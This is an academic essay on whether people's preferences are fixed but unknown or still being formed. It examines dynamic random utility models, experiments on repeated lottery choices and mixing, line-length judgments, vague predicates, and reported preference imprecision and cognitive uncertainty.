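Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study data on how often people choose each option today and how often they choose each option tomorrow, given what they chose today. They compare a person whose utilities may change in any way from one day to the next with a person who has a fixed but unknown utility and is learning about it. Both are sophisticated, in the sense that they correctly anticipate how their own evaluations may change. In data on single choices the two are indistinguishable. Over time they differ, because the learner's estimate on day *t* is her expectation of one fixed thing:

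*u*ₜ = E[*ũ* | what she knows on day *t*].

Here *ũ* is her true utility function. Today's estimate must therefore equal the average of her possible estimates tomorrow, weighted by probability, which makes her estimates a martingale. Her estimate may rise or fall, but she can't expect it to rise, because she would then already have reason to raise it.

The property has a consequence for choice. Offer her a menu of binding two-day plans that includes coffee on both days, tea on both days, and coffee today with tea tomorrow. The axiom of stationary consumption preference requires that, apart from ties, she never takes the mixed plan. If she now expects to like coffee more, she also expects tomorrow's information to favor coffee on average, so she should commit to coffee for both days. If she expects to like tea more, she should commit to tea. A person whose tastes change might foresee preferring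 coffee today and tea tomorrow. Frick and colleagues prove that, given their other assumptions, the axiom holds exactly when the choices fit a person learning about a fixed utility. (The basic model excludes a wish for variety, because what a person consumes today doesn't affect her utility tomorrow.)

They also derive a version for people who choose something each day without making plans. If a person chose coffee yesterday when tea was available, and today has only those two options, there must be some chance that she chooses coffee again. If all possible news would make her favor tea, she would have favored tea yesterday. This need not hold when there are more than two options. The man who hedged by taking the suburban house might learn for certain which taste is his, and would then never take the house from the full menu again. He would still take it over the flat if he found that he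 cared about quiet.

This condition, which they call consumption inertia, is weak. It rules out people who are certain to switch, but someone who switches 90 percent of the time can satisfy it. A more familiar sign of a stable taste is that people who chose an option yesterday are more likely to choose it today than people who chose something else. Frick and colleagues show that this stronger pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning about a fixed utility.

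Their result distinguishes a learner from other people whose tastes change, but it doesn't show that there was anything to learn. Suppose a woman has no taste until the last day, *T*, and until then has only leanings, which don't drift on average. We can define the "fixed but unknown" utility, *ũ*, as the utility she ends up with, *u*ₜ at *t* = *T*. By the martingale property, each earlier leaning equals the expected value of *ũ*, so her choices satisfy the formula and both axioms even though she had no taste to discover before *T*.

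Testing another of their axioms could reveal some kinds of settling. One group chooses between a mug and $6, and a similar group chooses between the mug, $6 and a pen. If the same share of each group takes the mug, then the people who took it should make the same later choices in both groups, because taking it reveals the same information about them. If seeing the pen changed what they chose a week later, that would conflict with every model in which utilities develop independently of the menu, whether the utilities are fixed or changing. We might expect that result if people form preferences partly in response to the options in front of them. But the pen might instead have reminded some people of something they already disliked about mugs.

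Duraj extends the approach to people who are unsure of both the facts and their tastes. For example, a student chooses courses and internships while learning about the job market and whether she would enjoy finance, technology, government, graduate school or a start-up. In one version of the model, her tastes evolve. In the other, called Gradual Learning, she is learning what her fixed taste is. An analyst can tell the two versions apart with dynamic data but not with static data. Using the learning version, Duraj shows how an analyst could tell when a student's uncertainty about her taste has ended, and which of two students learns faster. On the indeterminacy reading, the same calculations could show when a student has finished making up her mind.

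### Keeping one's options open

People also reveal what they expect to prefer when they choose which options to keep for later. Cooke imagines Alice, who knows how much she likes the bus but has never tried Uber. If she takes the bus today, she doesn't care whether she can choose again tomorrow or must take the bus. If she tries Uber today, she wants to have both options tomorrow, in case she loves it.

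The prospect of a later choice can even reverse her choice today. Suppose the bus is worth 5 to her, and Uber will turn out to be worth 8 with probability 0.3 or 3 with probability 0.7, for an expected value of 4.5. If she will walk to a new job tomorrow, she takes the bus today. If she will have the same choice tomorrow, taking the bus on both days is worth 10. Trying Uber today is worth 4.5, and tomorrow she will know which option she prefers, which is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. The total is 10.4, so she tries Uber. Cooke defines experimentation by this kind of reversal and proves that it partly reveals a person's uncertainty about her own taste.

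Ok and Tserenjigmid's experimenter already knows her favorite, but Alice experiments to find out what she likes. Her choices make sense only if she expects her evaluation of Uber to change. However, she might expect the ride to form her taste rather than reveal it. If the ride has a 30 percent chance of giving her a taste for Uber worth 8 and a 70 percent chance of giving her one worth 3, her calculation is the same as if it revealed a taste she already had. Cooke treats consumption purely as a source of information, but mentions other work in which it affects later preferences in other ways. Alice may also be wrong about what a ride will do. Her choice shows that she thinks she has something to gain from trying Uber, but it doesn't show that she already has a taste for it.

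Choices among menus are more useful for detecting plain noise. Frick and colleagues describe a model by Shaowei Ke of a person who has a definite utility function but expects to make random mistakes. She may prefer a smaller menu because it leaves fewer inferior options to choose by mistake. Suppose the woman knows that she prefers the mug to $6 but expects to take the wrong one 10 percent of the time. She would rather have the mug set aside for her than face the choice next week. If she instead expected to discover or form a preference by then, she would rather leave the choice open.

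### A learner and a settler with the same history

A small example shows how completely the two readings can agree over time. Anna prefers A or B but doesn't know which, and starts with a probability of 0.5 that she prefers A. Every day she receives a signal that is 80 percent accurate, which means that it points to the option she really prefers with probability 0.8. After one signal for A, her probability of preferring A is:

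(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

After a signal for B, her probability is 0.2. When her probability is 0.8, the chance that her next signal favors A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Such a signal raises her probability to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. With chance 0.32, the signal favors B and lowers her probability to 0.5. Her expected probability after the next signal is therefore 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as her current probability, as the martingale property requires.

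Bea has no preference between A and B, only a leaning, which also starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances. From 0.8 it moves to 0.94 with chance 0.68 or back to 0.5 with chance 0.32, and so on by the same rules. Her leaning moves as she thinks about the options, until she is firmly committed to one of them, but it isn't an estimate of anything.

Each woman chooses A when her number is above 0.5, chooses B when it is below, and tosses a coin at exactly 0.5. If we don't know which option Anna prefers and consider both equally likely, each woman chooses A on the first day with probability 0.5 and repeats her first choice on the second day with probability 0.68 + 0.16 = 0.84. Their probabilities also match for every later sequence of choices, because we gave Bea the transition probabilities that Anna has when we average over her two possible preferences. In a large population,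 half the Annas and half the Beas would end at A. Asking them each day how strongly they lean wouldn't help us tell them apart, because the probabilities of their answers would match too.

Econometricians have a closely related problem. Someone who had an accident last year is more likely to have one this year. This may be because some people are always more accident-prone, or because having an accident makes another more likely. James Heckman's 1981 chapter *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* traces the problem to work by William Feller in 1943 and by Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman in 1951. Earlier researchers had tried and failed to separate the two explanations by counting how many people had no accidents, one accident, two, and so on. Bates and Neyman showed that separating them requires each person's history.

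The Annas in a population differ from one another in lasting ways, since half of them prefer A throughout. The Beas all start out the same and come to differ because each woman's present leaning affects her next one. (In the accident case, the past event itself has the effect, and a person's past choices may do the same.) The histories that Bates and Neyman required are not enough to separate Anna from Bea, because we constructed Bea to have the same ones. Anna and Bea differ in what would have happened if their histories had gone differently.

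### What reruns would show

Suppose we could rerun one Anna, who in fact prefers A, many times from a starting leaning of 0.5. Her signals vary between reruns, but each signal has an 80 percent chance of favoring A. After 11 signals, she leans toward A in about 99 reruns out of 100. If we rerun one Bea from the same starting leaning, she leans toward A in about 50 out of 100.

A rerun holds the woman's preference constant, if she has one, and changes only what happens to her afterward. Even on the first day, Anna's choices in any two reruns would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whichever option she prefers, while Bea's would agree with probability 0.5. The populations look the same because equal numbers of Annas prefer A and B.

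Reruns would be strong evidence, but they wouldn't settle every case. A woman without a preference might still take A every time because of a passing mood or a habit of taking whatever is on her right. The experimenter could swap the options and wait for another mood, but he would have to decide which parts of her starting state belong to her preference. Conversely, a woman whose unknown preference had no effect on her impressions might choose A in only half her reruns.

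### Random starting points

A person can't make the same decision twice under the same conditions, because she remembers the first decision and may have been changed by making it. The nearest substitute is to randomly assign people different starting points and see whether their choices still differ later. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in whatever preferences their members already have, so any lasting difference between the groups must come from the starting points. Experimenters have used arbitrary numbers as starting points.

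Suppose an experimenter randomly pushes half the women to 0.8 and half to 0.2, perhaps by having them imagine owning A or owning B. The push must carry no information about what they prefer, and they must fail to discount it, since a perfect reasoner who knew the push was random would stay at 0.5. Afterward, the Annas keep receiving signals and the Beas keep moving by their usual rules. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the share leaning toward A among women pushed to 0.8 and the share among women pushed to 0.2.

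| Signals or steps after the push | Gap among Annas | Gap among Beas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 32 | 68 |
| 10 | 3 | 60 |
| 20 | less than 1 | 60 |

The two processes were identical before the push but differ after it. An Anna at 0.8 expects her next signal to favor A with probability 0.68. But the coin toss put her at 0.8, and half the women in her group really prefer B, so only half of the group's signals favor A. After one signal the group's average falls from 0.80 to 0.72, and it continues to fall toward 0.5. The Beas have no hidden preference, so their average stays at 0.80, and 80 percent of them eventually commit to A, compared with 20 percent in the other group.

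If people have unknown preferences that guide their impressions, the effect of an arbitrary starting point should fade as they gain experience. If they have no preference yet and are settling on one, with each leaning building on the last, the effect should persist. But these predictions depend on the two models, and someone who holds either reading can change the model to fit the results.

A defender of the ignorance reading can explain a lasting gap by saying that people stop too soon. If each Anna stops and decides as soon as her probability reaches 0.94 or 0.06, a gap of about 24 points remains permanently, even though every Anna has a fixed preference. The push might also bias how she interprets later signals, so that she keeps finding reasons for A, or it might change the preference itself. The experimenter can test some of these explanations, for example by requiring more experience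 before the final choice and checking whether the gap shrinks. If the gap stays at 60 points after long and varied experience, the remaining defense is that the unknown preference has very little influence on what people notice or feel.

A gap that fades can also have more than one explanation. People without preferences may reach the same place because they apply the same social norm or because one option is easier to justify. The push may also wear off before they start to decide. Suppose every Bea drifts back to 0.5 within an hour and only then begins to settle. Both groups will end with half their members at A, just as the Annas do. The experiment would show that the starting point made no lasting difference, but not whether each woman at A would have ended there again.

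## Variability in repeated choices

An experimenter can ask the same question again, though not rerun the original decision. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) compared repeats that people were unlikely to notice with repeats announced in advance.

The subjects were 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles, who chose between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery paid 38 tokens with probability 3/4 and 77 tokens otherwise, while the second paid 16 or 94 tokens with equal chances. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. Early in the session, each of ten pairs came up several times with other questions in between, and the experimenters didn't mention that questions would repeat. Later, the students answered seven of the pairs three times in a row, knowing that they would. For these two parts, they were paid for one randomly drawn answer, so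 they couldn't combine winnings from several answers, and they saw no results until the end.

Ninety percent of the students switched lotteries on at least one pair when the repeats were far apart, and 71 percent still did when the repeats came in a row. Almost all the switching was on four pairs that the experimenters had classed as hard because neither lottery was clearly better. Roughly a third to a half of the students switched on each of these pairs, whether or not they had been told that the pairs would repeat.

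The same thing happens with other people and other choices. Half of 26 students at Caltech switched on a single hard pair when the stakes were ten times as high. In two other groups, 34 percent switched when choosing between payments on different dates, and 42 percent when choosing how to divide money among three people. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the lottery experiment while tracking people's mouse movements. They found that 84 percent switched when they weren't told about the repeats and 65 percent when they were. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, used new lotteries with 109 students in Rome, who switched on 38 percent of hard pairs when the repeats were scattered and on 27 percent when they were consecutive. Part of that drop is probably because each pair came up four times in the scattered condition and three times in the consecutive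 one, which left fewer chances to switch.

### Switching on purpose

Unnoticed noise could easily explain switching between distant repeats, since a student might misread a number or change mood and not remember what she chose last time. It is a poor explanation for switching when students were told the same question would be repeated in a row. They took a median of 7 seconds over a hard pair the first time and 2 seconds over each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they weren't working out the problem again. They also knew what they had done, since 48 of the 49 who reported switching in this part had switched.

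When Agranov and Ortoleva asked the switchers why they had switched, 79 percent described a deliberate choice, most often to hedge or diversify. A typical answer was that some options "were not clearly better, would give each a try". Another 12 percent said they had changed their minds, and one student said the two lotteries were equally good. Of the students, 29 percent gave up a token at least once to have the computer toss a coin for them.

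Participants gave these explanations afterwards, when asked for reasons, and being asked the same thing three times may suggest that the experimenter wants different answers. Nobody switched on the announced pair in which one lottery was better whatever happened. That rules out careless clicking, but a bored student might still vary her answers when she has little to lose. Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that their data don't exclude a random utility model in which tastes change even between consecutive questions. Still, most of those who switched seem to have done so knowingly.

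Switching between the same two lotteries within a few seconds is a problem for the simplest version of the ignorance reading. Suppose a student doesn't know her own attitude to risk and estimates the expected utility of the first lottery at 10 and of the second at 9. If she takes the first lottery twice and the second once, and one of the three choices is picked at random to count, her expected utility is 9.67, compared with 10 if she takes the first every time. A learner of the kind described in the last section has no reason to switch so quickly unless her estimates tie. The simplest version of settling has the same problem, because a student who settled on the first lottery and kept to it wouldn't take the second moments later.

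Both readings have a version that does fit. Agranov and Ortoleva favor a model in which a person has a set of utility functions and values lotteries cautiously. For each function, she finds the sum of money that is exactly as good as a given lottery, and she values the lottery at the smallest of these sums. Suppose she has two functions that disagree about two lotteries as follows.

| Option | Value on function 1 | Value on function 2 | Smallest value |
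|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Lottery 2 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Even chance of each lottery | about $2.90 | about $2.90 | about $2.90 |

When a person does best by mixing two lotteries, she can do so by dividing her repeated choices between them. She may be hedging because she doesn't know her own preference, or compromising because she hasn't resolved a conflict, and her choices are the same in both cases. A person with no preference might also switch simply because nothing favors either lottery and she picks one arbitrarily each time.

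Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, likewise trace conscious switching to several possible sources, including incomplete preferences and hedging by people unsure of their preference. Their subjects could pay a small fee to choose an option themselves or have a computer choose at random for free. Most used the free randomization, as people might whether their preferences were incomplete or they were unsure of them.

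Agranov and Ortoleva argue that if the students had been forming their preferences during the session, switching should have become less common. Yet 71 percent of students switched in the later part. This is some evidence that they weren't quickly forming preferences, but it is equally evidence that they weren't quickly learning preferences they already had. The students resembled neither Anna nor Bea from the last section, who both become steadier as they go on.

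### Offering people their own mixtures

The cautious rule gives every mixture a definite value, so it also fits a person who has no doubts and just likes mixtures. Anyone who follows the rule should still want her mixture when somebody offers it ready-made. Adeney tested this prediction in *Motivating Mixtures* (2026) with 900 people online, divided among three versions of a two-part experiment.

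In the first part, two groups used a slider to mix lotteries A and B in steps of 10 percent. The third group chose between A and B ten times, and Adeney used the proportions of their choices as the mixture. In the second part, people divided weight in the same way between one of the original lotteries and their own mixture, which appeared as a single lottery. They could opt out of any question in either part and receive an undisclosed lottery instead.

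Someone might put 70 percent of the weight on A and 30 percent on B, and later have to divide weight between A and that mixture. Adeney derives a different prediction for the second choice from each of three explanations of mixing.

| Explanation | First part: A and B | Second part: A and her mixture |
|---|---|---|
| She has a real taste for mixtures | She builds the mixture she likes best | She puts all or nearly all the weight on the mixture |
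| She has a strict preference, with noise | She puts more weight on the lottery she prefers | She puts more weight on A |
| She is uncertain of her preference | She opts out | She opts out again |

The prediction for noisy preference assumes that a mixture of two options is always better than the worse option and worse than the better one. If she puts most of the weight on A because she prefers it, then A is also better than the mixture. Noise may still lead her to put some weight on the mixture, but less than half.

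People left roughly 10 to 15 percent of the first-part questions unspecified. When they did answer, they often put all the weight on one lottery, in about half of cases with the slider and two thirds with repeated choices. Of the remaining mixtures, 76 to 78 percent fit noisy strict preference. A taste for mixtures fit 15 percent in the main slider group and 11 percent in the repeated-choice group, both below the 18 percent that random answers would produce. In the other slider group, Adeney told people before the second part that their own mixtures would be among the options, and the figure rose to 24 percent. (An answer can fit both explanations.)

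This is evidence against hedging as the main reason for mixing, whether the hedger has an unknown preference or none. It conflicts with the reasons most of Agranov and Ortoleva's switchers gave for switching. Perhaps people like to try each lottery but don't like the single lottery that results from mixing them. Some may also have turned down their own mixture because it looked complicated, since Adeney found that people put less weight on lotteries with more possible outcomes.

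The support for noisy strict preference is modest. In the main slider group, 76 percent of the mixtures fit, but 68.5 percent would have fit if people had answered the second part at random. The chance figure is high largely because Adeney's scoring counts an even split in the first part as a fit, whatever the person does in the second. Excluding even splits, which make up about 40 percent of the fitting answers, about 65 percent of the mixtures fit, compared with about 55 percent by chance. Someone who doesn't know which lottery she prefers, or who has no preference, could also naturally choose an even split.

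A good fit also doesn't show that people had known preferences. Adeney's main example of noisy strict preference is the random utility model, and we have seen that its choice frequencies can equally come from learning about a fixed taste or from settling. A woman will put more weight on A in both parts if her impressions of her unknown taste tend to favor A, or if she had no preference at the start but settled on A in the first part.

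### What opting out shows

Adeney uses opting out as a sign of uncertainty about one's preference and treats an incomplete preference as the extreme case, so a high rate of opting out couldn't have distinguished an unknown preference from a missing one. The prediction that people will opt out twice doesn't distinguish them either. If two utility functions rank A and B differently, they also rank A and any mixture of A and B differently, so either kind of doubt should carry over to the second part.

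In the main slider group, people who had opted out of a first-part question answered the related second-part question 76 percent of the time. Adeney takes this as evidence against uncertainty as the main cause of mixing, because someone who couldn't choose the first time should still be unable to. But that person may have learned or decided something between the two questions. People who had opted out of the first question were also more likely to opt out of the second than people who had answered the first, at 24 percent compared with 6 percent. Some of that difference may come from people who tend to opt out of any question.

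The opt-out rate probably understates how many people lack a preference. Adeney regards it as a lower bound on uncertainty, because people tend to prefer answering to not answering and may dislike receiving a lottery they haven't seen. Someone who wants to leave the choice to chance can instead set the slider in the middle and know exactly what she will get. In the main slider group, 14 percent of the answers to first-part questions were even splits, more than the share of questions skipped. Adeney also excluded 24 participants for specifying too few answers, and they may have been the least decided.

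Opting out can also mislead in the other direction. A person who finds two lotteries equally good loses little by skipping the question, and so does a person who has a slight preference but is tired of the task. Adeney made everyone wait ten seconds before moving on, which reduces skipping from tiredness but not from indifference.

### Lines that differ only in length

In the experiments so far, the researcher doesn't know what a person's true ranking is, or whether she has one. Duffy and Smith (2020), in *An Economist and a Psychologist Form a Line*, avoid this problem by asking people to choose between lines and paying them more for longer ones. Length stands in for utility, so the researcher can check whether a choice was the best one by measuring the lines.

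In a later experiment, described in *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) also let people say that either line would do, in which case a computer tossed a coin. The 113 participants could look at only one line at a time but could switch between them as often as they liked. The longer line was always 240 pixels, or about 11 centimeters, and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. The experimenters told everyone that one line was always longer. Each person judged each of twelve pairs five times with the "either" option and five times without it, and the repeats weren't obvious.

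| Difference in length | Chose the longer line when they had to pick one | Said "either" when they could |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50% | 19% |
| 5 pixels | 69% | 15% |
| 9 pixels | 80% | 14% |
| 15 pixels | 91% | 9% |
| 30 pixels | 99% | 2% |

Most people (92 of 113) said "either" at least once, but they rarely did so consistently. In 518 cases, a person said it at least once about a given pair, but the person said it all five times in only 3 of those cases.

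These answers look much like those of a person who is unsure of her tastes. Choices vary most when the options are close in value, doubt extends over a range, and the same person is doubtful on one occasion and decided on the next. Yet one line was always longer and always paid more, so not knowing a sharp value is enough to produce the whole pattern. If the woman with the mug wavers from $4 to $8 and says "not sure" on some days but not others, her answers alone can't prove that she has no switching price.

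The answer "either" is also hard to interpret. Risk-averse people gave it more often, and Duffy and Smith suggest that some people may choose the coin because they know its odds but not the odds that their own judgment is right. Others may have picked a line at random instead of answering "either". The same complications arise with tastes, so they give no reason to read "either" as a missing preference there.

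### Vague words and unknown boundaries

Philosophers and psychologists had already used a comparison of this kind to argue for ignorance. In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999) asked some Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to say a man is tall, and others for the greatest height that makes it false. In one study, the average answers were about 180 and 164 centimeters. The researchers then asked about exact boundaries that the students didn't know, and again found a gap. One group put the smallest height for a man at least as tall as the average 30-year-old Italian at about 171 centimeters, and the other put the greatest height for a man below average at about 150.

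Bonini and colleagues, including Timothy Williamson, concluded that people think of "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location they don't know. They argued that both gaps arise because people would rather fail to apply a word than apply it wrongly, so each group gives an answer it considers safe. The same argument about preferences would be that people must have a hidden price for a mug, because they treat close choices between mugs and money much as they treat close pairs of lines.

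Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, point out that a theory without a hidden boundary also predicts the gap for "tall". Suppose there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and a man counts as tall only if he is tall wherever one draws it. The first group should then name a height near the top of the acceptable range and the second a height near the bottom. This is the indeterminacy reading applied to words, with acceptable boundaries in place of the functions in *U*.

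The gaps may come from the wording. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach note in *Vagueness, Logic and Use* that the students had to complete a sentence saying that a man is tall if his height is at least some number. A person who thinks the boundary is 170 centimeters can truthfully write 180. With the original wording, Canadian students left gaps for all three vague words that Serchuk and colleagues tested, but for only one of the three exact boundaries. When the researchers asked simply for the smallest or greatest height, age or film length, the gaps disappeared. For "tall", the smallest height for a tall man averaged 167 centimeters, which was lower than the average of 174 for the greatest height of a man who isn't tall.

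Even a close match would have been ambiguous. People often use "average height" loosely, so perhaps the students treated an exact term as vague. Serchuk and colleagues also describe two terms for which neither group should leave a gap, "equal to two plus two" and "average mass of extraterrestrial life". People calculate the first and guess blindly at the second. Similarly, a woman's answers about a mug could match her answers about lines even if she is estimating the lengths and has nothing to estimate for the mug.

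### Whether a difference would be evidence

Different answers might be better evidence than similar ones, and one difference is already apparent. When people compare the lengths of two lines, the difference in length strongly predicts how often they choose correctly. With lotteries, Agranov and Ortoleva found that the difference in expected value or expected utility did little to predict who would switch once they accounted for whether a pair was hard. If people were only making errors about a fixed utility, we might expect them to switch mostly where the difference in utility is small.

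But Agranov and Ortoleva had to estimate each student's utility function from a single investment decision, whereas the length of a line can be measured directly in pixels. Two lotteries may also differ in their best prize, their worst prize and the chance of each, while two lines differ only in length. People can find options that differ in several ways hard to compare even when one is much better for them, just as someone may compare two pies more accurately than a pie and a sorbet. The difference between the results could therefore come from the number of attributes rather than from a missing preference.

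The areas of rectangles would make a closer comparison, since judging an area means combining height with width. Duffy and Smith describe an experiment by Yoram Halevy, David Walker-Jones and Lanny Zrill in which people bet on which of two rectangles was larger or randomized between the bets. Halevy and colleagues attribute some of the behavior to incomplete preferences, although one rectangle was always larger. This is consistent because, even when a question has a right answer, a person may not have exact probabilities for the possible answers, as Levi argued, and so may have no preference between bets on them.

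An experimenter could come closer still by training people to value objects. She might pay them according to a hidden formula that combines an object's length and darkness, and let them practice until they judge well but can't state the formula. They would then have something like an unknown rate of exchange between the two attributes. She could match choices between these objects with choices between lotteries that people find equally difficult, and tell people that each pair will be repeated three times.

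Someone who thinks a trained object has a 60 percent chance of being the better one should choose it all three times. If she chooses it only twice, the chance that her paid choice is the better one falls to 53 percent. If people still divided their answers as often as they do with lotteries, deliberate switching would not support the indeterminacy reading. If they instead divided their answers on 10 percent of the trained pairs and 40 percent of the lottery pairs, that would be evidence against the ignorance reading, provided that people who don't know their own tastes behave like people who don't know the formula.

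Results from trained objects may not apply to lotteries. A person can look at a trained object again and get a new impression of it, but looking again at a lottery may tell her nothing new about her attitude to risk. She may also be more cautious about mistaking her own values than about losing a few cents. Suppose an unknown taste is equally likely to produce divided answers on 10 percent of pairs, as with the trained objects, or on 40 percent, the rate we expect from people with no preference. Under the ignorance reading, each divided answer then has a probability of 25 percent, so a single one favors the indeterminacy reading by 1.6 to 1. Adding more lottery pairs could never raise the ratio above 2 to 1, because one of the two equally likely versions of the ignorance reading predicts the same choices as the indeterminacy reading.

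## Saying "I am not sure", deferring and delegating

Asking people whether they are in doubt is simpler than inferring it from their switching between options. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) asked 82 people in Nottingham to compare lotteries with sums of money, using price lists like the one for the mug. The sums for each lottery rose in steps of 50 pence from its worst prize to its best. People could mark rows as unsure, but they still had to choose one switching point, even within those rows, because the experimenters would pick a row at random and give them what they had chosen there.

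On average, 87 percent of people reported an imprecision interval for each lottery, and the average width was a little over £4. Intervals were wider when the two prizes were further apart, averaging £1.00 for prizes £4 apart and £6.55 for prizes £24 apart, about a quarter of the gap in both cases. A larger gap also makes a longer list, so people could have produced this pattern by marking the middle quarter of any list. But on lists of equal length, the interval shrank to about 15 percent of the gap when one prize was almost certain.

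### Intervals that do not shrink

At the end of the session, people valued some of the lotteries again. Suppose a woman is learning what a lottery is worth to her, and the width of her interval is proportional to the standard deviation of her estimate. If she starts with almost no idea and each look gives her an independent impression of equal quality, then after *n* looks:

width is proportional to 1/√*n*.

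Her second interval should be 29 percent narrower than her first, or about £3 instead of £4.25. Cubitt and colleagues instead estimated that repeating a lottery widened the interval by 8 pence, with a margin of error of about 37 pence.

This is evidence against a learner who gains and keeps new information each time. But a learner may find out nothing new about her attitude to risk from seeing the same prizes and odds again. She may also have forgotten her first impression, since the experimenters put 15 minutes of unrelated tasks in the middle of the session, partly so that people wouldn't remember their earlier answers. A learner who starts afresh will be just as unsure the second time.

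The result is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that people were quickly settling on preferences. Everyone had already marked a switching point for each lottery. If marking it had settled their preference, they should have been less unsure when they saw the lottery again. Perhaps they marked a point only because the experimenters required one.

Under the cautious rule that Agranov and Ortoleva favor, a person should switch at the bottom of her unsure rows, if those rows run from the lowest to the highest value that any of her utility functions gives the lottery. But for a lottery that paid either £30 or £6, the average switching point was only 70 pence below the middle of the interval, while the bottom was more than £3 below the middle. People might switch near the middle either because they are guessing at an unknown price or because they have no price and want a reasonable place to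 stop.

### Doubt without payment

Nobody in this experiment earned more by reporting an accurate interval. Two people with the same switching point could expect the same payment even if one reported no doubt and the other reported a £10-wide interval. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that some people may therefore have reported doubt only to please the experimenters.

People who reported wider intervals moved their switching points more when they valued a lottery again, by about 11 pence for each extra pound of width. The effect is small, but it suggests that some of the doubt was real, since doubt reported only to be obliging should have had little to do with paid choices. The result fits both an unknown preference and a missing one, however. It also fits a woman who knows her price but says "not sure" because she expects to choose erratically.

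Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a financial reason to report doubt honestly. In their main experiment, 639 people compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank one gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The experimenters estimated each person's preferences from her answers, leaving out any comparison where she said she didn't know. If they drew one of these answers for payment, she received what the estimate predicted she would choose from a different pair. A careless guess could distort the estimate and cost her money.

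Of these participants, 39 percent skipped at least one of the 50 comparisons, but only about 3 percent of all comparisons were skipped. In another part of the session, the same people had to rank the same pairs with no option to skip or declare a tie. They reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated when they could skip, and 95 percent of them reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many of these people had incomplete preferences without being aware of it, though they accept that random variation in choice could also explain the reversals.

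The figure of 95 percent is less striking than it sounds. Each person stated about 45 strict preferences, so anyone with an independent 14 percent chance of reversing each one would almost certainly reverse at least one. Plain slips could produce that rate. If a person always knows her preference but gives the wrong answer 7.6 percent of the time, her two answers will disagree with probability:

2 × 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.14.

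Slips on this scale are plausible, because even when one gamble paid more than the other whatever happened, people failed to rank it higher 11 percent of the time. But more people reversed themselves on the comparisons that more people skipped, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 in the two sets of questions. Slips that were equally likely on every comparison wouldn't explain that pattern. Some comparisons are evidently harder than others, but that could be because the preference is missing, unknown or merely weak.

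### What "I don't know" can mean

Nielsen and Rigotti also asked whether the doubt came from beliefs or tastes. Just under half of the participants were uncertain how likely a verb was. Of these, 43 percent skipped at least one comparison, but so did 36 percent of those who were certain. When the experimenters told new participants the exact odds, 37 percent still skipped at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from "imprecise tastes" rather than imprecise beliefs.

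They represent imprecise tastes with a set of utility functions. Like the set *U* for the mug, this set fits either reading. Their comparison therefore helps to show that the doubt is about tastes, but it doesn't show whether those tastes are unknown or unformed.

Another of their experiments shows that people say "I don't know" when there is something to know. They asked 200 people to compare two gambles that both paid $14 if the word was not a verb. If it was a verb, the first paid *x* dollars and the second *y*. The experimenters had set *x* at 2 and *y* at 5 but didn't tell the participants. Anyone who wants more money would prefer the second gamble if she knew the amounts, yet 36 percent said they didn't know how they ranked the two. The participants lacked information about money, whereas the woman with the mug is unsure of her own taste. But if she had a price and didn't know it, we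 would expect her to say "I don't know" too.

We would also expect it if she had no price. Of the people who skipped comparisons, 75 percent gave as a reason that they "did not know which gamble (they) preferred". Taken literally, this implies that they preferred one of the gambles. But they picked this reason from a list the experimenters had written, and people also say they don't know which dessert they want when they haven't made up their minds.

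The payment rule may not tell the readings apart. A person with an unknown preference may have a leaning that is right 60 percent of the time, and she should report it because a good estimator could use even such weak evidence. A person without a preference has nothing to report. But participants couldn't mark an answer as a weak leaning, and the instructions explained little about how the estimation worked. A sensible person might well have withheld a guess that the experimenters would treat as a firm answer.

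### Cognitive uncertainty

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber ask people to value a lottery on a price list. A person's choices place its value to her within a range, such as $6 to $7. She then reports how certain she is, from 0 to 100 percent, that she really values the lottery within that range. Lower certainty counts as higher cognitive uncertainty.

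Enke and Graeber interpret the answers with a model in which each person has a best response, given her own preferences, but perceives it with noise. She compensates by moving toward a default, such as a middling amount. On average, then:

stated value = *λ* × true value + (1 − *λ*) × default.

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for people who are less certain. This predicts that uncertain people will respond less to changes in a lottery's odds, and Enke and Graeber found that they do.

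The finding supports the idea that doubt pulls answers toward a default, but it doesn't show that a true value exists. Suppose the woman with the mug has a true price of $7.20, a default of $5 and a *λ* of one half. Her average answer will be $6.10. Now suppose she has no price, and long thought could lead her to settle anywhere from $6.40 to $8.00, with an average of $7.20. If she starts from $5 and gets only halfway before she has to answer, her average answer will also be $6.10. If she is tired and gets only a quarter of the way, her average answer will be $5.55, the same as with a true price of $7.20 and a *λ* of one quarter.

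The question about certainty doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it presupposes that she has a value and is only about whether that value lies within the range. She could give a low number either because she has no value or because she has one and doesn't know it.

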